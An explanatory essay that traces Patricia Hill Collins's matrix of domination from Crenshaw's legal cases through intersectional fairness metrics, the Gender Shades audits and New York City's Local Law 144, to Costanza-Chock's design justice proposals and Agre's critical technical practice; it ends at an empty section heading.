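# Collins's Matrix of Domination as a Framework for Analysing AI Systems

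## What did Collins mean by a matrix of domination?

The matrix of domination is a sociological account of how racism, sexism, class exploitation and other systems of oppression work together in a society. The American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1990) set it out in *Black Feminist Thought*, a study of the ideas that Black women in the United States have developed about their own position. In her account the systems interlock, so none can be fully understood alone, and they produce privileges as well as penalties. People experience and resist these systems at three levels: personal biography, community and social institutions. In 2018 the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock brought the theory into work on machine learning by proposing to examine AI systems at each of the three levels.

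Collins wrote about work, family, schooling, churches, music and law, not computers. A lawsuit about a car factory is the easiest introduction to her theory.

### A claim that fell between two categories

In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers union under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. They had worked at GM's St. Louis plant and objected to the company's "last hired, first fired" rule for layoffs. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the plant's numbers. Before 1970 GM employed one Black woman there, a janitor. It hired 6 for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, which brought the total to 155 in a workforce of roughly 8,500. A recession followed, and in January 1974 GM cut the workforce from 8,561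 to 6,378. The layoffs reached workers hired as far back as late May 1968, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

GM kept women off most of the plant's assembly line until May 1970, but it had employed some white women, and no Black women, in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery. The trial court reasoned that because GM had employed women before the Civil Rights Act, the seniority rule had no past sex discrimination to carry forward, and it rejected the sex claim. It also refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women, holding that they could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

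In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used the case to criticise what she called a single-axis framework, which treats disadvantage as a matter of race or sex, one at a time. GM had hired white women, so the court saw no sex discrimination. By the same logic, an employer who treats Black men acceptably does not discriminate by race. Crenshaw argued that Black women are then protected only where their treatment matches that of one of these groups. Her term for the problem, intersectionality, has come to mean the analysis of how systems such as racism and sexism shape one another, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

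The trial court thought the race claim viable and wanted to merge it with another suit against GM. When the judge in the other suit refused, the court dismissed the claim without prejudice, which left the plaintiffs free to bring it again, though retellings sometimes say the court rejected this claim on its merits too. The Eighth Circuit then declined to "subscribe entirely" to the trial court's reasoning, upheld part of the result on different grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw notes that other courts had held that Title VII does protect Black women, so the case is weaker evidence about American law in general than its fame suggests. It still illustrates how two separate tests can miss a harm. The plaintiffs had opposed the merger for this reason, since a pure race claim would have defeated the purpose of their suit.

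The trial court worried that if Black women formed a protected class, so might any other combination of traits, and that classes would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw replied that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, since they cannot show that an employer mistreats white people in general or men in general. She had found no court that rejected their claims for this reason.

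Crenshaw concluded, however, that simply including Black women in an existing analytical structure would not solve the problem. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of her cases, a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting just two of them to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and the court saw no case for the company to answer.

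### From adding to interlocking

Collins came to the same difficulty from sociology. An additive model of oppression starts from one system, such as gender, and adds others, such as race, class and age, as further variables. In a hypothetical example, a factory receives 100 applications from each of four groups and hires 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and no Black women. White women and Black men each get 20 fewer jobs than white men. An additive model subtracts both differences from 60 and predicts that the factory will hire 20 Black women, but it hires none.

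A statistician can account for the missing 20 as an interaction between race and sex. Collins went further, proposing that researchers treat race, class and gender as parts of one overarching structure and assume that each system needs the others in order to function. She adopted this assumption for what it lets a researcher see, and did not present it as a finding from data. Under this assumption, the size of the penalty matters less than how the systems produce it together.

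Collins argues, for example, that the American ideal of a married couple, with a wife at home and a husband who earns a "family wage", depends on race and class as well as gender. A household can follow this ideal only if the husband's job pays enough for everyone, and American employers never offered such jobs to all men equally. By the same reasoning, a study of households headed by Black women has to examine racially segregated local labour markets, shifts in the city's economy, and local beliefs about race and gender. She thinks researchers who skip these end up relying on controlling images, her term for stereotypes, such as the matriarch or the welfare mother, that help to justify a group's subordination.

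Everyone has a place in the matrix, including the people who benefit from it. White women are penalized for their gender and privileged by their race, and depending on the context, one person can be an oppressor, a member of an oppressed group, or both at once. Collins thinks people recognize their own oppression more easily than their privilege. In her examples, white feminists confidently point to their oppression as women but resist seeing the privilege their white skin gives them, and radicals on the left tell women and people of color that class solidarity would end racism and sexism. Each group treats the oppression it knows best as the fundamental one. Collins quotes the writer bell hooks, who compared the systems of oppression to a house with a single foundation, the belief that some people are superior and others inferior.

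Collins does not rank the systems, but she does distinguish between them. Although racial segregation was harmful, it also produced Black communities whose own institutions gave people a base for resistance. Gender oppression cuts across these communities and reaches into families and intimate relationships, so people resisting it have fewer such institutions to draw on. Collins focuses on race, class and gender because these systems have affected African-American women most. Other groups may experience the matrix through religion, age or sexual orientation.

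### The three levels

Race, class and gender are the axes of the matrix. Collins adds a second dimension, the level at which people encounter them. She treats every level as a place where people can resist domination as well as experience it.

Personal biography means the concrete experiences, values, motivations and emotions that make up one life. Domination at this level includes domestic violence, and also the harm to a woman who comes to believe a controlling image of herself. Personal relationships can also give rise to resistance, and Collins names love relationships and motherhood as possible sources of freedom. She considers consciousness important because the same situation can look quite different to someone who brings other concepts to it. She uses this point against theories in which power operates only from the top down. She argues that such theories cannot explain why some women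 stay with abusive men when they have ample opportunity to leave, or why people keep resisting with almost no chance of winning. Her point about resistance is stronger than her point about abused women, because fear or lack of money can look like willingness from outside, and her remark that victims may "collude" in their own victimization barely accounts for this.

Community is the cultural context that members of a group share and that gives meaning to their lives. It gives people concepts to think with, standards for judging conduct, and confirmation from others that their reading of events makes sense. Most people belong to several such contexts. Domination succeeds at this level when members of the community adopt a dominant group's ideas. Collins's examples are the beauty standards that lead many African-American women to dislike their skin color or hair, and the beliefs about gender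 that lead some Black men to abuse Black women. Her examples of resistance are Black women's relationships with one another, the blues, and the work of contemporary Black women writers. She thinks dominant groups find this level harder to control than they want others to believe.

Social institutions are the schools, churches, media and other formal organisations that the dominant group controls. They teach literacy and useful skills, but they also demand docility and present the theories of elites as the only theory. Collins responds by listing women who produced theory even though such institutions excluded or marginalised them, including Sojourner Truth, an anti-slavery campaigner who had been a slave, and the novelist Zora Neale Hurston. She also points to resistance inside these institutions by the Black feminist scholars who had recently begun to publish in history and literature.

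### Standpoint and partial perspective

People in different positions in the matrix see it differently. A standpoint is the partial view of society that a group gains from its position. Collins argues that Black women's standpoint may be a preferred one from which to view the matrix, because specialists who speak for dominant groups are "in principle" more likely to deny that their ideas serve anyone's interests. She adds that Black feminist thought is open to criticism like any other, because "subjugation is not grounds for an epistemology". That is, suffering an injustice does not by itself make a person's account of it true.

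Collins applies the rule to her own group. She observes that Black women's literature celebrates strong mothers and Black women's economic contribution to their families but keeps "a curious silence" about domestic abuse. She attributes this silence to a wish to affirm the culture of an oppressed group, so loyalty to a group can keep its members from seeing some of the harm within it.

Collins proposes settling disputes between standpoints through dialogue in which each group speaks from its own position and admits that its view is incomplete. She rejects both the positivist view that neutral methods lead to absolute truth and the relativist view that every group's thought is equally valid. Both, she says, play down the inequalities of power between groups. In her account, the ideas that Black women, Latina lesbians, Asian-American women, Puerto Rican men and other groups each find true by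 their own ways of knowing become the most "objective" truths. Because this test depends on groups converging, it is less helpful where they continue to disagree or where the stronger group does not want to listen. Collins herself says that dominant groups have a vested interest in suppressing what subordinate groups know.

### The four domains of power

Ten years later, in the second edition of *Black Feminist Thought* (2000), Collins added sexuality and nation to the systems she studied and distinguished two terms that are easily confused. Intersectionality refers to particular forms of intersecting oppression, such as race with gender or sexuality with nation, while the matrix of domination refers to how a society organises these oppressions. She described that organisation in a new closing chapter on four domains of power.

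The structural domain consists of large, interdependent institutions, including the legal system, labour markets, schools, housing, banks, insurers and the news media. It organises oppression, and Collins's main example is racial segregation. People have resisted this oppression through boycotts, sit-ins, class-action suits and campaigns to change the law. They won real victories, but opponents found ways to undermine them. Drawing on Crenshaw's later work, Collins describes a rhetoric of color-blindness in which equality means ignoring race in every decision. Once that becomes the rule, any remaining gap between Black and white people looks like the fault of individuals or their culture, and those who complain of discrimination seem to want special favours.

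The disciplinary domain manages oppression through bureaucracy and surveillance. An organisation that is no longer allowed to exclude Black women can still watch them closely or hold them to different rules once they are inside. Resistance comes from insiders. One of Collins's colleagues, an administrator, compared her university to an egg that looks smooth from a distance but is full of fine cracks close up, and described her job as "working the cracks".

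In the hegemonic domain, ideas justify the other domains. School curricula, religious teaching, family histories and, increasingly, mass media make the existing order look like common sense. People resist by learning to criticise those ideas. Collins considers criticism necessary but basically reactive, so she also wants people to construct new knowledge of their own.

The interpersonal domain covers how people treat one another day to day. Two of Collins's students, one Black and one white, suspected a professor of prejudice, so each put her name on the other's paper. The Black student still got her usual C and the white student her usual A, each for the other's work, though one pair of papers proves little.

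### The 2017 revision

Collins (2017) revisited the scheme in *The Difference That Power Makes* and placed the matrix at the macro level, where it describes how a whole society organises political domination. Each society has its own matrix. The slave trade was integral to how both the United States and Brazil entered global capitalism, but racism, capitalism and sexism combine differently in the two countries, so a researcher cannot simply infer one country's matrix from the other's. The domains are tools for studying any particular matrix.

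Collins is firm that the four domains are a heuristic for sorting and noticing, not a causal account of intersecting oppressions. No domain determines what happens in another, and none matters more in general. A researcher may start with one form of oppression, such as racism, or with one domain, as long as she keeps the others in mind. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also invites the objection that no evidence could count against it.

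The disclaimer is in slight tension with the earlier texts. In 1990 Collins assumed that the systems need one another to function, and in 2000 she assigned each domain a role, using verbs such as "organizes", "manages" and "justifies". Both sound like causal claims. In 2017 she disclaimed causal ambition for the domains but did not withdraw the older assumption about the systems. Asserting that this assumption holds in a real case requires separate evidence.

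Collins's worked example is the effort to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 US presidential election. The table shows how she assigns four practices to the four domains, and lists the levels from the 1990 text that seem to fit each practice best.

| Domain | Practice in Collins's example | Nearest level in the 1990 text |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Legal action to declare voters ineligible | Social institutions |
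| Disciplinary | Moving a voting site for low-income Black voters into the sheriff's office | Social institutions, and the biography of each voter who has to walk in |
| Cultural (formerly hegemonic) | Fake news about widespread voter fraud, which casts some citizens as unworthy | Social institutions (the media) and community |
| Interpersonal | Encouraging white citizens to patrol polling places | Personal biography |

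Sorting the practices into domains is most useful for thinking about remedies. A court that restores voters to the rolls does not change the sheriff's office, the fraud stories or the patrols. Each practice needs its own response, and Collins also allows for campaigns that span several domains. She offers the case as an illustration and does not estimate how many votes any of the practices prevented. The boundaries between domains are also unclear. Another analyst might well call moving a voting site structural, because it is an official decision. Collins treats it as disciplinary, which fits her definition of that domain as one where people use everyday rules and public policy to uphold or challenge a hierarchy.

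Collins also revised the labels. In a footnote, she explains that she replaced "hegemonic" with "cultural" because the older term overemphasised domination, and scholars of culture had since shown how much resistance occurs there. She adds that "experiential" fits her current thinking better than "interpersonal", although she keeps "interpersonal" in the body of the article. In the same footnote, she dates "hegemonic" to a 1990s edition of her book, but the chapter on the four domains was new in 2000.

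### Why the levels do not turn into the domains

Collins's four domains reorganise the three levels rather than add a fourth. In 2000 she moved her passages on personal biography and on community, much of the text word for word, into the discussion of the hegemonic domain, which placed two levels inside one domain. She moved the passage on penalty and privilege to the interpersonal domain. Collins wrote that individual biographies lie within all the domains of power.

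In a school, for example, funding and location in a segregated city are part of the structural domain, and the way staff supervise and sort pupils is part of the disciplinary domain. A curriculum that leaves out Black women is hegemonic, and a teacher giving a pupil a lower mark because of her name is interpersonal. In Collins's 1990 scheme, the school is an institution, and a pupil's experience of all four domains is part of her biography.

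In 2017 Collins treated community as a third tool alongside the matrix and the domains because, she argued, people meet institutions through the communities they belong to and never simply as individuals. Unlike scholars who romanticise communities as safe havens, she held that people reproduce hierarchies there as well as contest them. In her account, Black churches gave women an organisational base for political work but also encouraged them to set aside their concerns as women for the good of the whole community.

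## What does a fairness analysis measure, and what does it leave out?

When Costanza-Chock proposed in 2018 to examine AI systems at Collins's three levels, machine learning researchers were already looking for discrimination with fairness analyses, which statistically compare a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. A fairness analysis needs a record of the decisions, a group label for each person and, for some measures, a record of the correct answers. It takes far less work than a sociological study, and it has led companies to fix products. Examining the three levels is worth the extra effort only if it reveals something that a fairness analysis does not measure.

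### Equal rates and equal errors

Demographic parity means that a system selects people from every group at the same rate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the condition as:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Ŷ is the system's decision, where 1 means selection. A is a protected attribute such as race, and a and b are two of its values. In words, a person from group a has the same chance of selection as a person from group b.

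Equalised odds also takes account of the correct answer, Y, such as whether an applicant can do the job:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

Among applicants who can do the job, the system has to select the same share of each group. Among those who can't, the share it selects by mistake also has to be the same for each group.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A system that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, because it would select 50% of the men and 25% of the women. To equalise these rates, an employer would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that when groups differ in their share of qualified people, no useful system can satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds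 and calibration (a score that means the same thing for every group) all at once.

Which condition to prefer depends partly on why fewer of the women are qualified. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two assumptions. The first, which the paper calls infra-marginality, is that differences in merit between groups are legitimate, so a fair system may reproduce them. The second, drawn from Collins, Crenshaw and others, is that racism, sexism and poverty have already shaped who gets to be qualified. Parity is then usually the better goal if the groups have similar underlying potential. The selection figures are the same under both assumptions, so they can't show which is right. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) leaves the choice open and lets the people involved assign weights to eight measures,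 some based on each assumption.

Both conditions also apply only to decisions. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one of them, a difference that neither formula measures.

### Equal by race, equal by sex

Now suppose that 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and a screening tool selects 160 of them.

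| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

The tool satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, yet it selects Black men and white women three times as often as Black women and white men. An auditor who tests one attribute at a time, as the trial court did in the General Motors case, misses this gap. Testing for subgroup fairness reveals it by comparing selection rates across combinations of attributes.

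Foulds and colleagues proposed a measure for such cases, called differential fairness. It compares every pair of subgroups, i and j, on every possible outcome, y:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε

The reported value is the smallest ε (epsilon) for which this holds throughout. If all subgroups have the same chances, ε is 0. In the table, the largest ratio for selection is 0.60 / 0.20 = 3, and the largest for rejection is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. The larger ratio determines ε, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. For race alone or sex alone, ε is 0. For comparison, US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

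The calculation has to include rejections because the gap between groups can be much wider for rejections than for acceptances. In another of the paper's examples, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. One group averages 10 and the other 12, with the same spread. The second group is about three times as likely to be hired, but the first is about ten times as likely to be rejected, which gives an ε of 2.34.

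Foulds and colleagues also prove that a limit on ε for full combinations of attributes holds for each attribute alone and for every partial combination. The reverse is not true, as the table shows.

The value of ε does not show which groups are disadvantaged. If the tool selected 60 Black women and 60 white men, and 20 from each of the other groups, ε would still be 1.10. Collins would want to know which of these patterns an employer had produced, and how it fitted with the rest of the labour market. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish whether discrimination caused a gap. They offer a variant for cases with a known alternative explanation. If university applicants chose different departments, for example, the variant measures the gap within each department.

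Reducing the gap is harder than measuring it. Foulds and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict income from US census data, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty for a high ε. The penalty cut accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. It lowered ε from 1.65 to 0.43 when measured on the model's predicted probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.60 when measured on the final yes-or-no predictions. An ε of 1.60 still allows a fivefold difference between subgroups.

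### Gender Shades

The best-known subgroup audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by sex and skin type.

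Overall, the three products were right about 88% to 94% of the time. Their error rates were no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. For the same group, the rates were 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These figures are for products from 2017 and 2018 and can't be used to judge current software. The lower error rates at the companies already audited suggest that publicity from the first audit mattered, although two companies are a small comparison group.

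This is the strongest case for measurement, and Collins's framework offers no such test. Because every product was tested on the same photographs, a buyer could compare the products, and a second team could have rerun the test without trusting the first. If a company had advertised its software as accurate for everyone, anyone could have shown with a spreadsheet that the claim was wrong.

### Too many groups, too few people

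*Gender Shades* compared four main subgroups. With two values per attribute, three attributes make 8 full combinations and ten make 1,024. Including every partial combination, such as Black women of any age, raises the count for ten attributes to 59,048. Each added attribute also divides the same number of people into smaller groups. If 10,000 applicants were spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each group would contain about ten people, and a single decision could change its selection rate by about ten percentage points.

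One remedy is to add a small constant to every count, which keeps rates away from 0% and 100%. With a constant of 1, a subgroup with two applicants and no selections gets an estimated rate of 25%. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues point out in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) that the constant ends up determining the result as the number of attributes grows.

Another remedy is to weight each gap by the size of the group. Michael Kearns and colleagues do this with statistical parity subgroup fairness, which multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the table, this gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If they made up 1% of applicants and the gap were the same, the figure would drop to 0.002. The weighting makes the estimates more reliable, but Foulds and colleagues object that it discounts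 the very minorities an intersectional measure should protect. Both points are right, and no formula can avoid the conflict, because a small group provides little data on how a system treats it.

Recent methods mostly avoid checking every subgroup. Němeček and colleagues use optimisation to search for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. During training, their program fits a classifier, finds the worst-treated subgroup, caps that subgroup's disparity and fits the classifier again. It often needs fewer than ten caps. They prove that the weighted gap picks out the same subgroup as a second measure, the difference between a group's share of the people selected and its share of the people rejected. In the table, Black women are 12.5% of those selected and 33.3% of those rejected. Because the gap is weighted, however, the search is unlikely to identify a very small group as the worst-treated.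 Němeček and colleagues accept that neglecting small subgroups is an inadequacy of the technical approach.

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much a person's attributes reveal about the system's decision. In the table, neither race nor sex alone reveals anything, but together they give a value of about 0.09. The training program is designed to reduce both this value and the prediction error. It estimates the value from small batches of data, and each batch must include enough people from every subgroup. But in one of the paper's image datasets, one subgroup is hundreds of times as large as another.

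### A law that requires subgroup figures

New York City requires this kind of analysis for certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

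The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In the table above, the ratios for race and for sex would all be 1.00, while those for Black women and white men would be 0.33. An audit under this rule would therefore reveal a gap that single-attribute tests miss.

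The rule's own example also shows the problem of small numbers. Among its 2,571 hypothetical applicants, the only group with an impact ratio below 0.8 is Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. An auditor could therefore leave out the only ratio below 0.8 for a sound statistical reason, although the summary would still have to include the group's number of applicants and selection rate. Crenshaw's helicopter case depended on equally small numbers.

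In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8. All these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. This supports the decision to require more than one breakdown, but it doesn't show how much the combined breakdown adds to the one by race.

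The audits were weaker than these figures suggest. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to the group being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and under a milder one the share was 28%. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure the tool at all.

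Most employers had published no audit. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other criterion, overrules other conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. They also use "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits cover one kind of bias and only race and gender.

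In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

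Enforcement may be changing. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive investigations from the department, which has a new commissioner and a larger budget. The firm also advised them to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

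### What the auditor takes as given

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still start from decisions that someone else had made, the first being the choice of categories. Local Law 144 uses those on a federal reporting form, which has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups. They leave out disability, age and class, although class is one of the three systems at the centre of Collins's theory. Researchers make similar choices when they lack data. In their test on census data, Monnier and colleagues divide everyone into "White" and "Non-White", which gives larger groups but hides any difference between Black, Asian and Native American people. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that intersectionality involves more than multiple protected attributes, although many fairness researchers treat the two as the same.

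Someone also has to decide what the system should predict. In an example from the city's rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women get a high score a third as often as the top-scoring groups, and the auditor reports a ratio of 0.33. The procedure doesn't require the auditor to find out what "culture fit" means or whether it has anything to do with the job. Equalised odds has the same weakness, though less obviously. If Y records how managers rated past employees, a tool can satisfy the formula perfectly by reproducing the managers' prejudices. Foulds and colleagues make this point about university admissions, where a model that accurately predicts grades also predicts the effects of poverty and racism on them.

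The audit often leaves out how an employer uses the tool, too. For tools that give scores, the city's formula counts how many people in each group score above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5% may produce quite different ratios. Employers may also rely on pooled data from other companies, even if those companies were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

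Fairness formulas start from a system that already exists. A tool that rejected every applicant would satisfy demographic parity. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, that Local Law 144 requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and go on using the tool without breaching this law. The audit does not examine whether anyone should have built the tool or who would have had a say in that decision.

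## How was the matrix of domination brought to AI?

In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock (2018) asked how racism, sexism and other systems of oppression shape decisions about what to build and for whom, which are made before a fairness analysis begins. Costanza-Chock wrote the essay in reply to Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and it was one of the winners of a *Journal of Design and Science* competition on Ito's theme, "resisting reduction". Two years later, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein brought Collins's theory into data science with their book *Data Feminism*.

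### More than profit

Ito criticised the fitness function, the measure that a system tries to maximise, such as revenue or hours of viewing. Costanza-Chock agreed that AI developers too often reduce it to efficiency and profit, but argued that capitalism is not the only system at work, because class, race and gender interlock and people live with all of them at once. If that is right, a company that stopped maximising profit could still build products that fail Black women. The essay mostly asserts this, though its opening example gives some support. A government agency earns nothing extra when an airport scanner with settings for only two sexes flags a trans passenger for a search, so profit alone explains the search poorly.

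Costanza-Chock wrote that most design processes ignore inequality, and that technologists who do consider it nearly always look at one attribute at a time. The essay therefore calls for intersectional audits, training data and benchmarks to become the norm. It holds up *Gender Shades*, which built a set of photographs for its audit, as the example to follow.

This is the best-supported part of the essay, but it requires only Crenshaw's intersectionality, and a statistician could accept all of it without reading Collins.

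Costanza-Chock also draws a less obvious lesson from Crenshaw's court cases, which is that judges decided whose figures counted. Some made Black women rely on statistics for all women, which hid the harm, and others, as in the helicopter case, allowed only statistics on Black women. In a case against a pharmaceutical company, the court awarded damages to Black women but would not extend them to Black workers in general. An auditor who picks a comparison group has similar power over the result. (On the General Motors case, the essay is one of the retellings that wrongly have the court reject the race claim on its merits.)

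### Questions at three levels

Costanza-Chock then turns to the matrix, quoting Collins's 1990 sentence on its three levels and proposing to explore how AI relates to domination and resistance at each. At the personal level, designers might ask how a design affects someone's chances in life and whether an interface affirms or denies that person's identity. A sign-up form that offers only two genders, for example, denies some people's identity. At the community level, designers might ask which communities a system fosters and which it suppresses, for instance through content moderation. The institutional level includes the funders, companies, investors, standards bodies, laws and universities behind AI, and the essay's example is immigration screening.

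The essay offers questions with examples, but it sets no order of work, no standard of evidence, and no rule for a team whose findings at one level conflict with those at another. Two teams could follow it faithfully and examine quite different things. The examples also do not show that the levels uncover harms other methods miss. Facebook's moderation guidelines had leaked, and civil liberties groups had fought the immigration system, before Costanza-Chock assigned either case to a level.

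The theory also changed slightly when Costanza-Chock applied it to AI. For Collins, community meant the shared culture through which people make sense of their lives. Costanza-Chock's example of the community level is a company's rules for its users, which Collins might well have classed as institutional. Collins also found resistance at every level, whereas only the immigration example in Costanza-Chock's essay includes people who resist. Most of the essay's material on resistance comes later, in a list of organisations such as Coding Rights, which works on data and human rights across Latin America.

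Costanza-Chock wanted to go beyond inclusion and fairness to what the essay calls autonomy and sovereignty. For example, Costanza-Chock asks what AI would look like if its designers set out to support indigenous knowledge. An audit cannot answer that question, because a community may not want a system even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

### Ten principles for designers

The essay ends with the ten principles of the Design Justice Network as practical guidance. Thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers first developed them at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit in 2015, three years before the essay, so they were not derived from the three levels. They do not name race, class or gender. Costanza-Chock expanded the approach in the book *Design Justice* (2020), which examines how design distributes benefits and burdens and how it reproduces or challenges the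 matrix of domination.

The principles mostly concern who controls a project. Suppose a city wants a chatbot for people applying for disability benefits. Under the tenth principle, designers first look for what already works in the community. They might find a telephone advice line run by disabled volunteers and conclude that the money should go there. If the applicants still want a chatbot, designers put the applicants' voices at the centre of the work (second principle), treat applicants as experts on their own experience (sixth) and act as facilitators (fifth).

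The team then judges the chatbot by its effect on applicants, whatever the designers intended (the third principle), and expects change to come from an accountable and accessible process rather than a launch date (the fourth). It shares its knowledge and tools (the seventh), works towards an outcome the community leads and controls (the eighth), and looks for solutions that exploit neither people nor the earth (the ninth). The purpose of the work is to sustain and heal communities and to seek liberation from oppressive systems (the first).

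An institutional analysis might have shown that the benefits office writes its rules without consulting disabled people. The principles turn such analysis into practice by specifying who should act on that finding. They are less helpful when applicants disagree, because they do not establish who speaks for a community. The sixth principle is also in tension with Collins's warning that suffering an injustice does not make a person's account of it true. Costanza-Chock repeats Collins's view that every standpoint is partial, but none of the ten principles describes how to test one account against another.

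### What makes a practice critical

The essay does not cite Philip Agre, who had described the same combination of building and criticism two decades earlier. Agre earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) described AI as a field that had never routinely examined its own assumptions. Researchers prized programs that worked. They gave parts of those programs names like REASON and GOAL, although the parts resembled human reasons and goals only loosely at best. They told critics that they had missed a basic technical point.

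*Critical Technical Practice and Democracy* (2017), a blog post on Agre, explains that this mattered because researchers looked for a technical cause when a program failed and did not question the idea of intelligence behind it. If a robot that plans every movement in advance keeps failing in a crowded room, a conventional engineer writes a faster planner. A critical engineer also asks whether people really act by making complete plans, and may end up building a different kind of robot. Agre wanted a field in which "critical reflection upon the practice is part of the practice itself". Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, stresses that questioning the foundations should also open up new technical possibilities. Northeastern University Library introduces the chapter with Agre's description of the person who does this work as having a "split identity", with one foot in design and the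 other in critique.

Agre mainly questioned how AI researchers pictured the mind, and Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, traces the philosopher Martin Heidegger's influence on this critique. Costanza-Chock asks about power, specifically who benefits from an assumption and who is harmed by it. In both cases, the answer has to affect what people build, or whether they build it. Theorists use the term "praxis" for this kind of action, informed by critical analysis.

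Two of Agre's observations apply directly to the matrix. Agre noticed that people without a background in social theory tend to hear structural criticism as an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, because they lack the idea that habits and language can keep a social order going without anyone intending it. Agre also observed that criticism takes time that somebody has to pay for. A foundation that supported military research funded the first five years of Agre's graduate study, and Agre read philosophy and literary theory alongside the technical work.

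### *Data Feminism* and the four domains

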